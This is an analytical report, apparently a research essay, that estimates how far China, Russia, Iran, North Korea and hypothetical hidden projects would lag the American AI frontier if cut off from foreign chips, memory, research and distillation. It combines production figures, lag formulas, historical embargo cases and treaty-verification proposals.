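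The best-documented training on Ascend chips started from V4-Pro, a finished model. In July 2026, a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute said it had further trained all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters on at least 1,000 910Cs. Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement gave no benchmarks or efficiency figures, but the institute's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives both.

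With the publicly available training recipe, the chips did useful calculation at 11.67% of their peak speed. Communication took up more than half of their working time. The slowest operation, part of V4's method for handling long texts, kept the arithmetic units less than 10% busy because the chips were fetching scattered data. Each training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, most of which finished in less than 20 millionths of a second. The engineers divided the work differently among the chips, ran data transfers during calculation and merged many of the small programs. They also built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest ones.

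These changes nearly tripled utilisation to 34.22%, which has the same effect as nearly tripling the number of chips. The new figure is close to the 35% assumed for H100s in the earlier example. The refined model's average score on problems such as scheduling and transport planning rose from 70% to 77%.

The result is good evidence that immature software was wasting much of the Ascends' speed and that engineers can recover it. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, which takes far more chips for much longer. The engineers also tuned their programs for a single model. Nvidia's users can draw on years of shared work by a large open-source community, while Ascend users have to do more of the work themselves whenever a model's design changes. AI agents could reduce that disadvantage.

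### LongCat and the chips behind it

The strongest case of pre-training on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the same as V4-Pro. *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's own description of the model, says that all the training ran on "AI ASIC superpods" over millions of accelerator-days, and that Meituan never had to go back to an earlier saved version.

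The description doesn't name the chip's maker or give the number of chips. GMT8 Press reported that the usual figure of 50,000 to 60,000 comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record* attributes "more than 50,000" to Meituan itself, but xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, found no official count. The number is at least plausible. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that the run would have taken about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends.

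They also conclude that the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar, because Meituan said that each had less than 80 gigabytes of memory and a 910C has 128. But a 910C contains two dies with 64 gigabytes each, and *SLAI T-Rex* counts 64 gigabytes per processor. If Meituan counted the same way, it could have used 910Cs, in which case 50,000 processors would be only 25,000 910Cs.

If the chips were Ascends of either kind, they probably contained foreign memory and perhaps foreign logic dies. LongCat is therefore good evidence that Chinese engineers can run a very large training job on Chinese-designed chips, but poor evidence of what Chinese factories could have supplied.

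A smaller case has the same weakness. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon K100 accelerators, which together have the peak speed of about 44 H100s. Each K100 has 64 gigabytes of HBM3, a type of memory that no Chinese company was making in volume at the time.

LongCat is also weaker than the best models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Meituan reports a score of 59.5% for LongCat, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that LongCat trails by a wide margin on some other tests. Independent tests place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

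The next step would be a model like Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though they had to guess how much data Moonshot used. They calculate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this training in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026, which would be more than enough. At the same efficiency, all 240,000 would need about 14 months for a 10^27 FLOP run. Keeping that many chips working together for that long would be much harder than anything Chinese developers have reported doing on domestic hardware.

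### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most recent measurements put the leading Chinese models three to twelve months behind the leading American ones. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, for reasoning alone.

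The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. CAISI included two benchmarks with questions that developers could not have trained on, whereas developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally. DeepSeek also compared its model with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while CAISI included the newer GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 appeared to narrow China's gap with the United States. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general capability index and second on Vals AI's, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3's high rank on general tests doesn't refute Amodei's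 claim, because a model can match the leaders in coding while trailing them elsewhere.

The measured gap also depends on timing, because new models arrive in jumps. It looks smallest just after a Chinese release and grows again with the next American one. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after K3. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* also finds a longer cycle, in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new approach, such as training models to reason, and others then copy it. An average over several years is therefore more informative than any single comparison. Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is seven months, according to the headline of *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

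These figures all measure the time since American models had the same capability. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which will be longer if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did. The figures also describe developers with access to Nvidia chips. No evaluator has published a comparable lag for a model whose developer demonstrably used only Chinese-made hardware.

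### What full isolation would take away

Algorithms spread between countries much more easily than hardware does, which is the best reason to expect an isolated developer to do better than we would predict from its chip supply.

The leader can use the same methods, however, so shared progress leaves the ratio between the two sides' effective compute unchanged. It does shorten the follower's lag in years, because the leader passes through each level of capability faster. The lag formula then becomes

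lag = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(leader's yearly compute growth × yearly software gain)

With a hundredfold gap in compute and fivefold annual growth, the lag is 2.9 years if software does not improve. It falls to 1.7 years if both sides' software improves threefold a year, and to 1.2 years if it improves tenfold. This helps explain how Chinese developers can trail by only months with so much less compute.

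A developer cut off from foreign knowledge would lose part of that advantage. If its software improved threefold a year while the leader's improved tenfold, its lag would grow by almost four months every year, even with a constant gap in compute.

How much China would lose without foreign research is uncertain, because it now produces a good deal of the research itself. V4 combines several of DeepSeek's own inventions with the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and Muon, a training method also from the United States. Losing foreign open models would matter less, since Interconnects considers China's K3 the strongest open model ever released. Developers could also keep using models they had already downloaded. Refining V4 in Shenzhen, for example, required no new foreign model, although V4 itself probably relied heavily on Nvidia.

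The effect of losing American models to distil is harder to judge. Interconnects infers from K3's strength that distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little to it, if anything, but outsiders cannot see what data Moonshot used. Distillation would help least with a new capability, because the follower must wait until the leader has a model to copy.

An isolated developer could replace some foreign research with its own, but research also takes compute. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final training run may use a fifth or less of a programme's total compute, with experiments, smaller trial models and refinement taking most of the rest. A developer with enough chips for 10^26 FLOP in total could then put about 2 × 10^25 into its final model, and less if it first had to rediscover methods it could once have read about. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the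 GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

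## Turning the evidence into an estimate of delay

Comparing historical cases shows which kinds of project isolation harms most, although no single case shows how long it would delay AI. Current production figures then allow a rough estimate of that delay in years.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the lag at first sample is the time between the leader's first working example and the follower's, unless otherwise noted in the entry.

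| Case | Target | Quantity needed | Foreign inputs | Lag at first sample | Lag or shortfall in volume | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Fixed | A few | Stolen design, seized uranium | 4 years | Little volume needed | Unknown |
| Chinese atomic bomb | Fixed | A few | Soviet training, part of a plant | 19 years | Little volume needed | Unknown |
| Basic centrifuges | Fixed | Many simple machines | Published design, ordinary tools | About 2 years from start of work | Unknown | Unknown |
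| German synthetic fuel | Fixed | Millions of tons | Romanian oil for part of the supply | None, as German chemists led | Half of supply after 10 years | 2 to more than 4 |
| Indian rocket engine | Fixed | A handful | Soviet design, bought stages | 20 years from start of work | Little volume needed | Unknown |
| Soviet computers | Moving | Millions of chips | Copied designs, some factories | 3–8 years for chips and mainframes | 100–1,000 times fewer microprocessors | Unknown |
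| East German memory chips | Moving | Millions | Smuggled samples and machines | About 4 years | 240 times below economical output | About 20 |
| Chinese fighter engines | Moving | Hundreds | Russian engines in the meantime | Unclear | About 20 years | Unknown |
| Huawei AI processors | Moving | Hundreds of thousands | Dutch machines, Korean memory, Taiwanese dies | About 4 years | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing output | About 3.4 |

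Frontier AI keeps advancing, requires large numbers of processors and depends on many inputs being available at once. Of the historical cases, only the Soviet and East German chip programmes share all three features. Synthetic fuel also had to be produced in large volumes. Jet engines are similarly hard to manufacture, but an air force needs only hundreds of them.

Huawei's lag in producing a first sample is close to East Germany's, but its shortfall in volume is much smaller. The lag comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's H100, which is twice as fast and first shipped in 2022. The cost multiple is based on an assumed price of $20,000 for the 950DT and a price of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The two chips may cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth. But Nvidia's price includes a large profit, so the gap in production costs is probably wider than the gap in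 prices.

### What so few cases can support

The nine rows provide less evidence than nine independent cases would. The Soviet and East German programmes faced the same embargo, had the same kind of economy and relied on each other's components, so together they count as little more than one case.

Historians also tend to write about programmes that mattered. Hymans's list of nuclear projects shows how much this can distort an estimate. The ten that succeeded took about ten years on average, but the other seven had not produced a bomb by 2013. Someone who knew only about the successes would expect a ten-year delay and overlook the two in five projects that failed. The chip programmes in the table do not come from a complete list like his, so their failure rate is unknown.

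The effects of an embargo are also hard to separate from those of bad institutions, though the CIA's 1985 assessment has some evidence on both. The Soviet Union was about five years behind in magnetic-core memory, and the CIA believed that the American lead had held through the 1970s even as American firms turned to semiconductors. If Soviet engineers had been behind only because American technology kept advancing, they should have gained ground in core memory during that shift. But the CIA also thought that a complete foreign factory or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily, so denying the Soviets these must have had some effect.

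The lag also varied between similar products. The CIA matched six American microprocessors with Soviet copies, which appeared four to seven years later. This history suggests that a cut-off actor would produce a first sample several years late and fall further behind in volume, but it doesn't support a more precise estimate.

### From a share of output to years of lag

Current output figures give a more precise estimate, using the lag formula for a follower with a share *s* of the leader's output. If that output grows by a factor *g* each year, then *t* years ago it was smaller by a factor of *g*^*t*. The follower stands where the leader stood when *g*^*t* = 1/*s*, so

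lag = ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*)

| Follower's output as a share of the leader's | *g* = 2 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.8% (Huawei in 2026) | 4.7 years | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 5.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.5% (Chinese HBM only, 2026) | 7.6 years | 5.8 years | 4.8 years |

Errors in the production figures have a limited effect on the estimated delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the share. If Huawei made twice as many processors as Epoch AI estimates, its lag would shrink by only eight to twelve months.

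The growth rate is harder to choose. According to Epoch AI, it fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year recently. Epoch's longer series for Nvidia's installed chips gives 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

Nvidia's sales history provides a check that doesn't depend on a chosen growth rate. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia sold about 0.27 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.1 million in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2024. Huawei's expected 0.88 million in 2026 matches Nvidia's sales in the twelve months to about November 2023, so the lag is 3.1 years. Nvidia's output grew about 2.8-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, and at that rate the formula gives 3.2 years.

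With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's installed base grew by about 0.8 × 10^20 in 2020 and 2 × 10^20 in 2021, which puts Huawei between five and six years behind. Epoch AI's older and newer series differ by nearly a factor of two where they overlap, so this estimate could be off by about nine months. If we also count processors with ordinary memory, which could come from Chinese suppliers, output rises to about 0.5 million H100-equivalents and the lag falls to three and a half years. In both cases, production still depends on imported lithography machines.

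### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to twelve months in most recent measurements, and by an average of seven months since 2023. These lags are much shorter than the lags in chip output because a model depends on the chips that one developer can gather, wherever they were made, and on methods that spread easily between countries.

Foreign processors account for part of the difference. By ChinaTalk's count, they roughly tripled the computing power available to Chinese companies by the end of 2025. Rented computing power is the least certain part of this total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, though the upper figure is the most that could have been available to rent.

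A follower can also put a larger share of its chips into one project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If Huawei's entire 2026 output went to one developer, that developer would have about as much computing power as OpenAI had in mid-2025. It would be a year and a half behind OpenAI, which is half the lag in chip output.

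China has mostly not used this option. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's share of the world's AI computing power at barely 1%. In the project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's computing power and gives two thirds of it to a single national effort, while the leading American project has 15–20%. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would put China only five to nine months behind in compute. But China is not isolated in this scenario, and its share would be much smaller if it were.

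The largest single sites show how much computing capacity has been concentrated in one place in practice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The world record was 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the site is 2.2 years behind. The formula also gives 2.2 years, because Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record doubles every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, but the record had passed that level by February 2025. The lag would therefore grow to about three years, even though Horinger's processors contain foreign parts.

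Shared algorithms explain much of the rest. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 times as much training compute as Kimi K3, based on the estimates for the two models. If the leader's training runs grow threefold to fivefold a year, that gap equals 2.3 to 3.4 years of growth. If both sides' software also improves threefold to tenfold a year, the expected lag falls to between 11 and 20 months.

This is still 4 to 13 months longer than the average measured gap. Distillation may explain some of the difference. Better training data, tests that favour Chinese models or an underestimate of K3's training compute could also explain it. The available evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

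### What each loss would add

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much further behind China would fall without each of these advantages:

added lag = ln(factor by which compute falls) ÷ ln(leader's yearly compute growth × yearly software gain)

The product in the second logarithm ranges from 9 (threefold growth in both) to 50 (fivefold growth in compute and tenfold in software).

| What the follower loses | Assumption | Added lag |
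|---|---|---|
| American models to distil | Distillation explains none or all of the remaining 4–13 months | 0–1.1 years |
| Foreign processors | Compute falls threefold | 0.3–0.5 years |
| Foreign memory and dies | Domestic output falls 1.8-fold to 7-fold | 0.1–0.9 years |
| Concentration | Four equal projects share the chips of one | 0.4–0.6 years |
| Foreign research | Software improves threefold a year, the leader's tenfold | 0.3–0.4 years for every year of isolation |
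| New chips of any kind | Compute stops growing | 0.3–0.6 years for every year of isolation |

Losing distillation, foreign processors, and foreign memory and dies would widen Chinese models' lag from an average of seven months to about one to three years. The full effect would take time to appear, because developers could keep using the foreign processors they already owned.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the first two rows of the table give a similar range, from about 10 to 26 months.

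A full embargo would cause a lag that grows over time. If China's supply of new chips stopped at the end of 2026 and domestic lithography could not replace it until 2033, its models would then be roughly three to seven years behind, or six to eight if China also lost foreign research and its own software improved more slowly as a result. A sudden stop is a pessimistic assumption, since existing machines would keep working for a while.

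The chip lag is now only three to four years because SMIC uses machines that China cannot yet make. In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind in lithography, according to the AI Futures Project. The longer a full embargo lasted, the closer the lag in chips would come to the lag in machines.

These ranges assume that capability rises smoothly with compute. If a major new method worked only at a scale the follower could not reach, the lag would be longer.

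### Forecasts of national shares

Most forecasts of national shares of computing power measure where it will be located or who will own it, so they include imported chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, expects China's share of world AI computing to rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, with the United States a little below 70%. These shares are measured in gigawatts, which overstates the share of a country with inefficient chips. In H100-equivalents, the forecast puts China's current share at about 5%.

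IDC's forecast suggests slower growth. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that IDC expected China's computing capacity to rise from 1,037 × 10^18 operations a second at the end of 2025 to 2,782 × 10^18 by 2028. That is equivalent to growing from about 1 million H100s to 2.8 million, or 1.4-fold a year. The world's capacity is growing faster, so China's share would fall. IDC's starting figure is well below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, possibly because it omits smuggled processors.

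Forecasts of what China can make for itself are lower. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, China could make around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028, which implies a lag of about five years at 2.5-fold annual growth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which would add a year to the lag. It forecast this fall even though it assumed Huawei would make 2 million processors in 2026, half a million more than Epoch AI later estimated. The article argues for keeping export controls, but its figure for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's.

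Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei in 2030 would only match a level that Nvidia's yearly output passed between 2025 and 2026, a lag of more than four years. The delay is similar for individual processors. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

A quick end to the memory shortage would change these forecasts most. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, and calculate that it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made no other advanced chips. With enough memory, 20 million dies would give Huawei about a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 computing output. The lag measured against that output would fall below two years.

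If the leader's growth slowed, a given gap in output would represent more years of delay but would be easier to close. Europe 2031 projects that worldwide growth in AI computing will fall from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. A follower with a twentieth of the leader's output is 3.8 years behind at 2.2-fold growth, but would be more than 13 years behind if the leader had grown 1.25-fold a year for that long. If the follower doubled its output every year, it would never catch a leader growing 2.2-fold, but it would catch one growing 1.25-fold in about six and a half years. The ratio of outputs is therefore a better guide to a follower's disadvantage than the number of years when growth rates change.

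A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030, because China might have mastered EUV by then while American developers run short of electricity. China does have an advantage in electricity, but most forecasts put commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s or later. If China does overtake the United States with domestic chips, it is more likely to do so around 2040 than in the early 2030s.

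### How far AI could speed up toolmaking

AI could shorten these delays by speeding up the development of chipmaking machines. The AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help with the software that runs lithography machines, measures wafers and corrects patterns before printing. It suggests that later systems could run automated laboratories, learn more from each experiment and help factories build machines faster. It does not quantify the overall effect.

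The possible gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *a* times as fast, then

new duration = old duration × (1 − *p* + *p*/*a*)

The AI Futures Project's earliest date for commercial Chinese EUV production, 2037, is about ten years away. If software, design and analysis make up 30% of the remaining work and AI makes them ten times as fast, the project will take 7.3 years. If they make up 60%, it will take 4.6 years. Even if AI did this part of the work instantly, the project would still take seven years in the first case and four in the second.

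The smaller share is more plausible, because much of the remaining work is physical. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished processor, so ten improvements would take nearly seven years if each had to wait for the results of the one before.

AI could reduce the number of trials by choosing better ones, and engineers could test several changes at once on different wafers. Simulation could also replace some experiments, but engineers must check it against measurements from real machines, and China has few advanced domestic ones. AI might therefore take two or three years off a ten-year programme, but commercial Chinese EUV production before 2030 would remain very unlikely.

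AI can help sooner with software for existing chips. The engineers in Shenzhen who nearly tripled the useful speed of their Ascends used an AI agent to help, although their results do not show how much it contributed. At 2.5-fold annual growth, tripling the useful speed of every Ascend would cut the lag by about 1.2 years without a new factory, as long as Nvidia's users did not make similar gains.

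The leading companies can use AI too. ASML and TSMC have far more factory data for AI to learn from, and their countries have better models and more chips to run them. AI is therefore more likely to help China reach a fixed goal, such as making 5 nm chips, than to help it close the gap with companies that are also speeding up.

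## Small sanctioned states, hidden projects and rogue AI systems

China can try to replace foreign chipmaking because it has a huge home market and hundreds of ASML's machines. Other sanctioned states have far less to work with. Russia lost access to advanced chips in 2022 and has only a small chip industry, and Iran's and North Korea's are even smaller.

### Russian chips since 2022

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia designed its own processors and had TSMC make them. The most advanced, MCST's Elbrus-16C and Baikal Electronics' Baikal-S, used a 16 nm process. After the invasion, Taiwan restricted the supply of more advanced chips to Russia and Belarus, according to 3dtested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*. TSMC also stopped making the Russian designs.

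No Russian factory could take over, because even 65 nm is far too coarse a process for frontier AI chips. 3dtested's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry* reports that chipmakers such as Mikron can produce at 65 nm and 90 nm, while heise online's *Chip production* mentions only 90 nm. A 2006 Intel desktop processor made at 65 nm had about 2 million transistors per square millimetre, whereas SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million. A Russian copy of Huawei's Ascend would need more than fifty times as much silicon and far more electricity.

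Old chipmaking processes are good enough for many weapons, but Russia still relies on imported chips for weapons too. Heise online reports that researchers found Texas Instruments chips made at 40 nm and finer in misfired Russian cruise missiles.

The factories also depend on foreign machines. Russia can make only 12% of the 400 tools its chipmakers use, and having to smuggle in critical equipment has made it 40–50% more expensive. The government wants domestic alternatives for about 70% of this equipment and plans to spend $2.54 billion by 2030. China's national chip fund has about 19 times as much for its current phase alone.

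Russia is far behind its plans for lithography. The official roadmap called for domestic production at 90 nm by the end of 2025, 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030, according to Shilov's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*. In April 2026 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) had only just begun selling a machine for 350 nm, a level leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. ZNTC plans to start producing a 130 nm machine in 2027, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026).

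MCST hopes that the first Russian 28 nm factories will open between 2028 and 2030 and that chips will follow by 2031, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Since ZNTC will only just have a 130 nm machine by then, the factories would almost certainly need foreign lithography. Chips made at 28 nm would still be of some use for AI. Google's first AI processor, which it began using in 2015, was made on a 28 nm process and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of an H100's speed. Google used it only to run models, because its arithmetic was not precise enough to train them.

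Russia also has a roadmap for EUV, published by the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod. It starts with a 40 nm machine in 2026 and gets below 10 nm by 2037, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. The machines would use light with a wavelength of 11.2 nm instead of ASML's 13.5 nm, which would print lines about 17% narrower with equally good optics. But no company sells mirrors, light sources or resists for that wavelength, so Russian engineers would have to develop parts that Chinese engineers can at least copy or buy second-hand. Lee and Kuo's *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development* traces the idea back to December 2024. Tom's Hardware finds the new roadmap more realistic than some earlier ones, but those fared badly. The AI Futures Project's earliest date for commercial EUV production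 in China is also 2037, although China has far more money and already has an EUV prototype.

### Russian models and imported processors

Russia's AI developers therefore rely on processors from abroad. In late 2021 the search company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber had four large machines with about 4,500 Nvidia A100s between them, equivalent to roughly 1,400 H100s. At 35% utilisation, these would take about eight months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's training run, and 65 years to perform 10^27.

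Russia has obtained more since, though nobody has published a reliable total. Trade records that Bloomberg examined in 2024 showed an Indian pharmaceutical company exporting 1,111 high-end Dell AI servers to Russia in five months. If each held eight processors as fast as an H100, these shipments alone would have raised Russia's earlier total about sevenfold and cut the 65 years to about nine. Smuggling on this scale can sustain a national AI industry, but it leaves Russia far short of what a frontier training run needs.

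Sber has nevertheless trained a large model from scratch. GigaChat 3 Ultra, released in November 2025, has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and closely follows DeepSeek's published design. Even if Sber used 20 trillion training tokens, the run would have taken only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Other Russian developers have started from Chinese models. Yandex based YandexGPT 5 Pro on Alibaba's Qwen, and the online bank T-Bank did the same for T-Pro.

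The best Russian models of 2026 are probably two or more years behind the American frontier. This is an inference from compute and from a broader estimate in a 2025 MIRI treaty proposal, which suggests that the closest developer outside the United States and China would need a couple of years to catch up. Russian users can be less far behind if they download Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, but they will get better models only as fast as Chinese developers choose to release them.

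### Iran and North Korea

Iran has capable computer scientists but no factory that can make modern processors. Its better-known language models, such as PersianMind and Dorna, are versions of Meta's open Llama models that Iranian developers trained further on Persian text. In 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform built on open-source software. Officials said it would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. Building such a platform is easier than training a large model.

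North Korean researchers publish on machine learning, sometimes with Chinese co-authors, and have worked on speech recognition, face recognition and simulated combat. There is no public evidence that North Korea has trained a large language model, but it could afford the hardware. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy 48,000 H100s at $31,000 each. Those chips would draw about 73 megawatts in a country with chronic power shortages, and would take almost two years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. North Korea would also have to get tens of thousands of processors past export controls and keep them running without Nvidia's help.

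Of these three states, only Russia has shown that it can do more than adapt open models. Adapting them can still be dangerous, because a model good enough to help with hacking or weapons is useful to a state even if someone else trained it.

### A stock of chips that only shrinks

A hidden project could be much better equipped than any of these states. Suppose a government sets aside many chips for a secret programme and then cannot buy more, because each purchase might expose it. If 7% of the chips fail each year, about 80% (0.93^3) still work after three years.

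The 7% figure is illustrative but reasonable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and processor memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. That is a yearly rate of about 9%, although many of those chips could still work afterwards.

Better algorithms can easily outweigh such losses. If they get three times as efficient each year, the project's effective compute after three years is

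0.93^3 × 3^3 ≈ 22 times its starting level

A leader that uses the same algorithms and doubles its stock of chips every year reaches 2^3 × 3^3 = 216 times its starting level, so the gap between them becomes ten times as wide.

| Years | Hidden project's working chips | Hidden project's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
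| 1 | 93% | 2.8 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 86% | 7.8 | 36 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 80% | 22 | 216 | 10 |
| 5 | 70% | 169 | 7,776 | 46 |

By the share-to-lag formula, a project that starts with 1% of the leader's effective compute would fall further behind in the first three years, from 2.6 years to 3.9. But a model may become dangerous at some fixed level of effective compute, for example because it can then help a novice build a biological weapon. In that case, the hidden project will cross that level as long as its own effective compute keeps growing, regardless of the leader's progress. Algorithms need to improve by only about 7.5% a year to make up for the broken chips.

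How long this takes depends mostly on how fast the project's algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to gain 100-fold | Years to gain 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 2-fold | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 13.8 | 20.8 |

A hidden project might well get less than the usual threefold gain. It has fewer chips for experiments, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, many of the best methods help mainly at scales it cannot reach. It may also have trouble recruiting good researchers in secret. But its researchers can read whatever others publish, and a delay of a few years doesn't matter if the only goal is to cross the threshold.

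If a treaty stopped everyone else and the leader's effective compute stayed constant, a hidden project that started with 1% of that compute and tripled its own each year through better algorithms would catch up in four and a half years.

### What treaty proposals assume about hidden chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI proposal for a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

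At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored group of this size could therefore just about reach the banned amount, but slowly. The limits would also weaken over time if, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years, the same 16 chips could match, in a two-year run, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today, which is nearly as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

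This is why their proposal restricts research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The fixed-stock example supports their reasoning, though not necessarily the restriction itself, because algorithms account for all of the hidden project's growth.

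The United Nations (2025) gives the usual argument for basing verification on hardware, which is that AI developers need computing power and their need for it is expected to grow. Verification requires inspectors to check what declared data centres are doing, and governments to satisfy themselves that there are no undeclared ones. The second task is harder, and its difficulty depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

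By these estimates, intelligence agencies would probably notice a single site large enough for a frontier training run. The estimates are less informative about how many chips a state could hide in total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about twice as many as the example run of 10^27 FLOP needs. Not all of these chips should be counted as hidden for the purposes of a treaty. American officials had trouble tracking the sales, but they had no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and the Chinese government had little reason to help.

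*Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (July 2026), includes a similar agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the United States and China would trace chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides audit. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

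The fixed-stock example shows that the decade estimate depends on how fast the hidden project improves its algorithms and how much computing power it starts with. The project would need more than ten years for a 100-fold gain only if its algorithms improved by less than about 1.7-fold a year, well below the threefold that Scher and colleagues assume. It may also start with substantial computing power. In one branch of the scenario it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in little more than two months. The estimate is therefore plausible only if AI becomes dangerous well beyond the level of 2026 models and few new methods reach the project.

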